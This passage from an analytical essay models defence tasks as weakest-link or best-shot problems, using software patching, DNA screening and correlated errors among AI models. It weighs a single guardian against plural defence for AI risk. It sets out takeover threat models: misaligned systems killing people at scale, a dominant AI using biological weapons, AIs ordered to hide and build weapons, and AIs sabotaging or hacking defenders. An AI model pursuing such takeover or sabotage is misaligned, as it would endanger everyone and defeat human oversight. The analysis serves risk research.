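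The harm such a delay does to other people depends on what an intruder can do next. If a flaw exposes only the computer that has it, the computer's owner bears the loss and has good reason to act. If the intruder can move from that computer through a company's whole network, every other machine on the network depends on the least protected one. The public is also at risk if the network controls something like a power grid, and the company's own losses may then be too small to make it careful enough.

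Companies have some reason to be slow, because a rushed repair can break the system it is meant to protect. In November 2026, outages struck Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the outages appeared to come from routine updates, security repairs or other malfunctions. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes a security executive as saying that emergency repairs go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

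The evidence that haste caused these outages is suggestive but thin. Federal officials and lawmakers think it likely (Starks 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). Banks and the NSA share that view (Stanciuc 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). They are well placed to know what changed in their own systems, but they may prefer this explanation to an attack or neglect. None of these accounts gives the share of repairs that went wrong, which a company would need to decide how long to test.

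Suppose a repair for a security flaw has a 2% chance of causing an outage if installed immediately, a week of testing cuts this to 0.5%, and a break-in would do fifty times as much damage as an outage. Testing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in through that flaw during the week is below 0.03%. It probably is for most flaws, since researchers disclosed about 100,000 in 2026 and attackers are known to have used 1,363 of them. For a flaw that attackers are already using, a week may be far too long.

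A company can also wait and see what happens to others who install the repair first. But if every company waits, nobody learns anything and all of them stay exposed. This is another volunteer's dilemma, which the supplier can solve by choosing a small share of computers to receive the update first.

### Technologies that change the rule

Automatic updates show how a technology can change a task's structure. They let the supplier install a repair for everyone, instead of relying on each user to notice and install it. Lazy users are then no longer a weak point, but a faulty update can disable all the computers at once. AI that writes reliable repairs could similarly change the maintainers' stage, because outsiders could supply most of the work, though the maintainer would still decide whether to accept it.

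Technology can also create more places where a defence may fail. Suppose that 100 companies sell synthetic DNA and each has a 99% chance of screening its orders properly. If their failures are independent, the chance that all of them do so is 37%. If 1,000 equally reliable laboratories then buy machines that make DNA, the chance that every laboratory screens properly is about one in 23,000. But if 20 equally reliable manufacturers built the screening into the machines and users could not remove it, screening on the machines would depend on 20 manufacturers instead of 1,000 laboratories, and the chance that all 20 did it properly would be 82%.

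AI models that find flaws are harder to classify, because they help both attackers and defenders. They have made it easier to find flaws, which is the first stage of software defence, but attackers can also use them to find flaws that maintainers have not repaired. Whether they make people safer depends largely on whether repairs are also written and installed faster.

### Is one reckless AI developer enough?

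Some writers on AI risk class the prevention of an AI catastrophe as a weakest-link task. They fear a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) that is capable enough to kill people on a vast scale or take control from them. One such system could be enough, however careful every other developer was. On this view, the risk grows with the number of projects. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 23% with five projects and 64% with twenty.

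The argument assumes that attack is easier than defence. Its supporters point out that human bodies are fragile, that a system could threaten a few powerful people instead of fighting everyone, and that biological weapons may be easier to make than to stop. If a careful developer built a safe system three months before a reckless one built a dangerous system, the careful developer might not achieve much in that time.

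In reply, other writers argue that one safe and capable developer might protect everyone. It could discover how to make advanced systems safe and publish the method. It could persuade governments and competitors to change course by producing evidence that ordinary training leads to dangerous systems. It could also show that a careful company can still make money, and use its own systems to defend people against a dangerous one.

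Discovering a safety method is a best-shot task, since one success is enough if the developer shares it. Every developer able to build a dangerous system then has to adopt the method, and a company cannot adopt it on a rival's behalf. Evidence and a good example may persuade many developers, but one who ignores them can still cause the catastrophe. Only defence against a dangerous system that already exists would protect people from that developer, so the dispute depends on whether such a defence can work.

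Suppose that each project has a 5% chance of producing a dangerous system, and that defenders with safe systems contain any such system with probability d. Each project then causes a catastrophe with probability 0.05(1 − d), and if the outcomes are independent, n projects cause at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05(1 − d))ⁿ.

| Chance of containing a dangerous system | 5 projects | 10 projects | 20 projects |
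|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 50% | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The task is purely weakest-link in the top row, where only fewer or more careful projects can reduce the risk, and becomes close to best-shot towards the bottom. With 20 projects, raising d from 90% to 99% cuts the risk by about as much as removing 18 projects. Two people can therefore agree about how reckless developers are but disagree about what to do, because one expects defence to fail and the other expects it to work.

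The formula treats d as fixed, but it would vary. A defence that failed against one dangerous system would probably fail against a similar one, so later failures would not be independent. The containment chance would also fall if the dangerous system were much more capable than the defenders' systems. Both sides could therefore be right at different times. While AI systems are too weak to cause a worldwide disaster by themselves, one careful developer can do a lot of good by discovering and sharing methods. Once a system can design weapons that nobody knows how to stop, one reckless developer may be enough to cause such a disaster.

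The evidence about d from software defence is mixed. A capable model found thousands of flaws quickly, which is consistent with the best-shot view. But seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had repaired only about an eighth of the reported flaws in open-source software, and an even smaller share of computers will be running all the repairs. A safe developer with a lead of a few months would have to get its protection through the same slow stages of repair and installation. People would probably work faster if a dangerous system were already loose, and they could start with the flaws it was using. The later stages would be even slower against an engineered pathogen, because people would have to manufacture and deliver any treatment an AI system designed.

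### States that would pay for safety alone

The dispute also affects what a single state can do. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions argue that companies and countries may free-ride on one another's spending on AI safety. The exception is what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, whose members have enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. A great power might be in this position and could, for example, set and enforce safety standards mainly for its own sake.

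However, a large stake is not enough unless the state can reduce the risk from abroad. Suppose a state would lose $10 trillion in an AI catastrophe, the chance of one is 10%, and its own developers account for 2 of those 10 percentage points. Perfect regulation at home would be worth $200 billion to the state. A defence that contained half of all dangerous systems, wherever they came from, would be worth $500 billion. If no such defence can work, the state still faces the other 8 points of risk however much it spends at home. To reduce that risk, it has to persuade, pay or compel foreign developers to be careful.

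Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting on their own may speed up the race to build advanced AI. In the example, the state's defence programme could frighten its rivals into taking greater risks. If this doubled the chance of a dangerous system, containing half of such systems would only bring the total risk back to 10%.

Sharing can be dangerous too. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures require advanced AI capabilities and others help to create them. Publishing such a measure may make careful developers safer, but it may also help more developers become able to build a dangerous system. A state can avoid this by keeping the measure secret, but then the measure protects others only if that state also defends them. Blomquist and colleagues divide AI safety into technical tools, knowledge and institutions, and this problem is most serious for technical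 tools. Rules for reporting accidents reveal much less about how to build a powerful system, so states can share them at little risk, though each developer still has to follow them.

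## One guardian or many defenders

A single guardian can change how much effort goes into a defence task and how reliably that effort works. The two effects are worth judging separately, because an arrangement that ends free riding may also allow one mistake by the guardian to harm everyone.

A guardian that counts everyone's benefit has no other defenders to free-ride on. In the earlier summation example with a hundred identical defenders, it would supply the optimal effort and cut the risk of failure from one in ten to one in a thousand. In a weakest-link task, it can send money and staff to the worst-protected place without first persuading or paying the owner.

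The guardian might also misunderstand the threat, in which case no amount of effort would work. If the chance of this is s, the guardian's risk of failure is about s plus one in a thousand. The hundred separate defenders fail one time in ten because of free riding, even if they never misunderstand the threat, so the guardian is safer as long as s is below about 10%. In the earlier example with two defenders, free riding raised the risk only from 7% to 10%, so an s of just over 3% would cancel the guardian's advantage.

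The comparison assumes that the guardian takes everyone's benefit into account. A national agency answers to one country's government, and the long delay in funding NASA's asteroid search shows that even a country with good reason to act may fail to do so.

### When defenders fail together

Suppose ten defenders each succeed with probability 0.9. If the task needs all ten to succeed and they fail independently, it succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If they always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 90% of the time. When one success is enough, independent defenders do better. They all fail about once in ten billion attempts, while defenders that fail together do so one time in ten.

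Defenders with the same equipment, training and instructions are prone to common-cause failures, in which one flaw makes several of them fail together. Uniformity therefore helps in weakest-link tasks and diversity in best-shot tasks, at least against accidents.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model in which, with probability ρ, all the members share one outcome, and otherwise each succeeds or fails independently. This ρ measures correlation and is unrelated to the ρ in the CES formula. The table applies the model to the ten defenders.

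| Successes needed out of ten | Independent (ρ = 0) | Partly correlated (ρ = 0.4) | Fully correlated (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (weakest link) | 35% | 57% | 90% |
| 9 | 74% | 80% | 90% |
| 8 | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| 7 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1 (best shot) | almost 100% | 96% | 90% |

Uniformity quickly loses its advantage once a task can tolerate some failures. If eight of the ten defenders succeeding is enough, independent defenders do slightly better. The gap also narrows when defenders are more reliable. If each succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed 90% of the time when they are independent and 99% of the time when they are uniform.

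A little correlation harms a best-shot task far more than it helps a weakest-link one. Raising the correlation ρ from 0 to 0.01 increases the chance that all ten defenders fail from one in ten billion to one in a thousand, but the chance that all ten succeed only from 34.9% to 35.4%. Adding defenders does not solve the problem. At ρ = 0.4, two defenders both fail 4.6% of the time, and ten all fail 4.0% of the time.

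The calculation changes when an attacker looks for the shared flaw. Suppose that studying one design takes the attacker 3 units of effort and reveals a usable flaw half the time, and that each site it can then enter is worth 1 unit of effort. If ten sites use ten different designs, studying one of them brings in 0.5 units on average, so the attacker doesn't bother. If all ten use the same design, the study brings in 5 units on average. So the uniform defence attracts an attack that ten different designs would not, and half the time all ten sites fail.

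Diversity gives less protection against an attacker who needs only one breach and will use whatever resources it takes. With time to study all ten designs, that attacker would find at least one flaw 99.9% of the time, compared with 50% if there were only one design. Different designs limit how much a single flaw can destroy, but that helps little if losing one site is fatal.

### Do copies of one AI model count as many defenders?

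A thousand copies of one AI model may have a thousand owners, who decide separately how much to spend on defence. The copies therefore count as separate defenders in an analysis of free riding, but they may not in an analysis of reliability, because they may share the same flaws.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) sorts the work of AI teams by rules that include the maximum, the minimum and the sum. The study ran up to 30 copies each of 13 small open-weight models. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time on average, and at least one of 30 copies was right 54.4% of the time. If the copies had been independent, at least one of two would have been right 57% of the time, and at least one of 30 almost always. Majority voting among the copies gained almost nothing. On rough numerical estimates,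 errors shared by all copies of a model made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging their answers reduced the error by only about 6%.

Today's leading models are far more capable than these, and most of the small models had to answer before explaining their reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The reason for them probably still applies. Copies of a model tend to fail on the same problems, so running more copies adds little when the first one fails.

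Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

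*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) contains figures that can be used to test the comparison of ten defenders on real data. Nine models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On average, a model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 32% of the questions. The middle column below shows what would happen if the models failed independently and all the questions were equally hard.

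| | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models right | 3% | 29% |
| All nine models wrong | 0.004% | 5.1% |

The nine models would have succeeded ten times as often as nine independent models on a task that needed all of them to be right, and failed more than a thousand times as often on a task that needed only one to be right. Their observed failure rate on the second kind of task, 5.1%, is between the rates expected for two and three independent models.

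Kohli measures the loss of independence with a standard statistical formula. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three sets of questions that Kohli used. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models gave the equivalent of 1.6 independent evaluations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although some of the outcomes may have been in their training data.

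Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how to read such numbers. Two models that both fail hard questions will seem correlated even if they have nothing else in common. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that every model shares looks like a hard question. Kohli instead measured difficulty by disagreement among people, and found that it explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Models may, however, find different questions hard than people do.

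When several models fail together, the cause affects the remedy more than the danger. If nine models all miss a new pathogen, it spreads whether they share a flaw or the problem is hard. A different kind of model might help if they share a flaw, but a hard problem calls for a better model.

Mixing models does help somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which majority voting among three AI-written versions of a program reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. It also warns that a different brand name is weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping data and test on the same benchmarks. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a vote among three models that listed hazard codes for chemicals corrected 36 of the 37 errors that single models made. However, one model failed on only one of the seven substances and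 another on only three, so there was a four-in-seven chance that their failures would not overlap by chance alone.

Separate defenders may also choose the same system. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared system can look best to each user and still leave everyone worse off, because its failures are correlated. Suppose that ten agencies share a best-shot task, that the leading AI model succeeds 90% of the time and the runner-up 85%, and that the two models fail independently. If all ten agencies use the leader, and its copies succeed or fail together, they succeed 90% of the time. If one agency switches to the runner-up, the group's success rate rises to 98.5%. But switching lowers that agency's own success rate by five percentage points, while all ten share the gain, so an agency that governments judge by its own record has little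 reason to switch. Diversity is then a public good too, and a single guardian that ran both models would be more diverse than ten agencies that all bought the leader.

### Defenders that do harm

The calculations so far treat failure as the worst thing a defender can do. But an asteroid deflection that falls short could move the impact to another country, and a faulty software repair can disable the computers it was meant to protect. Suppose that each defender is effective with probability 0.70, useless with probability 0.28 and harmful with probability 0.02, independently of the others. One effective defender is enough to protect everyone, and one harmful defender is enough to spoil the result. The chance that n defenders provide protection without harm is

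0.98ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ,

which is the chance that none of them is harmful minus the chance that all of them are useless.

The first column of results uses these numbers. The next two keep the chance of being effective at 70% but change the chance of harm. The last returns to a 2% chance of harm but assumes that any effective defender can stop a harmful one in time.

| Defenders | 2% harmful | 0.2% harmful | 10% harmful | 2% harmful, but others can stop them |
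|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 88.2% | 90.7% | 77.0% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 96.8% | 72.1% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 91.6% | 98.4% | 65.5% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 90.2% | 98.8% | 59.0% | 99.8% |

The best number of defenders is five at a 0.2% chance of harm, three at 2% and two at 10%. These figures assume that harm is no worse than a lack of protection. If it is worse, fewer defenders may be best. At a 2% chance of harm, a second defender is not worth having if harm is more than about ten times as bad as a lack of protection, and having no defender at all is better if harm is more than 36 times as bad.

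If all copies of a model always behaved alike, they would score 70% in every row, because extra copies would add neither protection nor a new chance of harm. But if they all turned harmful together, they could do more damage than a single copy.

The percentages are invented, so three defenders is not a recommendation. The first and last columns are more useful to compare. If nobody can stop a harmful defender, each new defender beyond the first few makes everyone less safe, but if defenders can check one another, more of them are always better. Writers who disagree about a single guardian for AI often disagree about which of these situations we would be in.

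### The case for a single guardian

The best-known argument for centralized prevention is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that case, banning the research would at best have delayed the discovery, and nobody could have removed the materials from the world.

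Deterrence would not be enough either. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the consequences. In a world of 8 billion people, that is at least 8,000 attackers. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the police could have no more than a 1 in 76,000 chance of missing each one. Bostrom therefore considers surveillance of everybody, for example by requiring each person to wear a device with cameras and microphones. This would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of the world's income.

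This is a weakest-link task, and some states might never be willing to watch their citizens. Bostrom therefore also calls for a global institution that can compel every state to do its part.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* applies similar reasoning to AI systems that obey their owners and can improve themselves. Each owner could order a system to hide, build factories and develop new weapons, and the first to attack would probably win. Scrupulous owners would hesitate, which would give the least scrupulous an advantage. The essay's hope is therefore that the first groups to control such systems will stop others from building them. It cites Steve Byrnes, who reaches a similar conclusion by considering systems that nobody controls, which could, for example, set off a nuclear war before people had secured their networks.

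A reader objected that if the first attacker wins so easily, the first group to build such a system should also be able to stop the rest easily. The author replied that the attempt might be bloody even if it succeeded, and that the worst group might be the one that tries. The reply is fair, but it weakens the case for a single guardian, because being first is no evidence of good intentions.

Bostrom accepts that a guardian could be dangerous. Anyone who captured it would control every defence. If it was wrong, it might never allow the experiments that would show a better way. People might also regard it as less legitimate than their own governments and reject its authority. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball and whether the benefits of a guardian would outweigh these dangers.

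### The case for many defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is a leading advocate of plural defence. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, provided they do not give more power to a central authority. He argues that the danger often comes from the centre. For example, he says that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Such an error is a common-cause failure, because it can mislead every country that relies on the same advice.

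In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin discusses a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a single AI system gains control of the world and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He replies that defenders would also have advanced technology by then. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and better immunity by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Epidemiologists usually put the R₀ of measles at 12 to 18, so each measles case would then lead to at most one other. Without the cleaner air, it would still lead to about three or four.

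Buterin calls this approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves. Its main strength is that a city that filters its air protects its own people first, even if other cities do nothing. Like the islander who builds a dyke around his own land, the city turns part of a weakest-link task into one it can do for itself. Buterin adds that the risk of an attack partly failing could deter an AI system that already held a powerful position and had a lot to lose.

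He sets three conditions for such defences to work: the authorities that run them must not all be puppets of the dominant AI, that AI must be unable to hack them all at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody sees a need for defence. Each condition rules out a common-cause failure. If a thousand cities bought their security from one supplier, and the dominant AI ran that supplier, they would meet none of the conditions.

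Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that people sometimes have to go after the threat itself, as when they hunt wolves. Societies catch murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. He fears that the misaligned systems would also develop the defensive technology, and could sabotage whatever might stop them. In the same discussion, Abram Demski points out that even thousands of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. The evidence on correlated errors supports him, although giving the same wrong answer to a test question is very different from sharing a plan to take over the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that people rarely build defences ahead of time, even after a disaster such as Covid. This lack of effort would be a problem even if the defences worked perfectly.

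Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson also disagree about how far behind a defender can safely be. Kokotajlo thinks a well-behaved AI six months behind a dangerous one would probably lose. Davidson expects that building the physical means for a takeover would take years, so a six-month lag would be tolerable. He therefore opposes merging all advanced AI development into one project. If Davidson is right, defenders could check one another, as in the last column of the table above, but if Kokotajlo is right, only the most advanced AI counts as a defender.

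The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that building one dominant AI is not the only way forward, and would prefer international regulation of AI development by a body like the UN Security Council. Buterin wants to slow the development of superintelligent AI, possibly through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

### Mixed designs

The stages of a task can be divided between one guardian and many defenders. A shared provider, or a small group of providers, can handle a best-shot stage such as designing a vaccine. Local defenders then carry out the weakest-link stages under common standards, with help for those who cannot meet them. Project Glasswing already divides software defence roughly this way, although it cannot make anyone install a patch.

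A common standard can require the same mix of designs at every site, so that no site relies on just one. Suppose that ten sites must all hold and that two designs are available, each of which works 90% of the time, either at every site or at none. If all the sites use one design, they all hold 90% of the time. If every site installs both designs and needs only one to work, they all hold 99% of the time, provided that the designs fail independently. If the designs' failures have a correlation of 0.4, the figure is still 95%. Installing both costs more, and it works only if combining them does not create a new way for them to fail.

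Another option is to reduce the number of places that have to be perfect. Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers rather than letting anyone own a machine that does it. If each provider has a 99% chance of screening properly, the chance that all of them do is 97% with three providers and 37% with a hundred. This centralizes one dangerous service without requiring surveillance of the whole population.

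Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Every owner would then have a reason to secure their equipment, and nobody would have to direct the work. But like other liability rules, this one would be hard to enforce after a catastrophe.

He also describes a way to pause AI development without giving one authority control of it. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same approval would cover every chip, so the bodies could not single out one company. Any one of them could stop the chips by refusing to sign, so stopping the chips is a best-shot task and keeping them running is a weakest-link task.

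Requiring two refusals instead of one would change the balance between missed emergencies and unjustified refusals. Suppose that the bodies judge independently, and that each recognises a real emergency 70% of the time and has a 1% chance each year of refusing without good reason. The results would then be as follows.

| Refusals needed to stop the chips | Real emergency stopped | Needless pause in a given year |
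|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 3% |
| Two | 78% | 0.03% |

If a real emergency came once in a hundred years, Buterin's rule would be better as long as missing it was more than about 15 times as bad as a needless pause. But if all three bodies relied on the same AI system to judge the danger, they would stop only 70% of emergencies under either rule.
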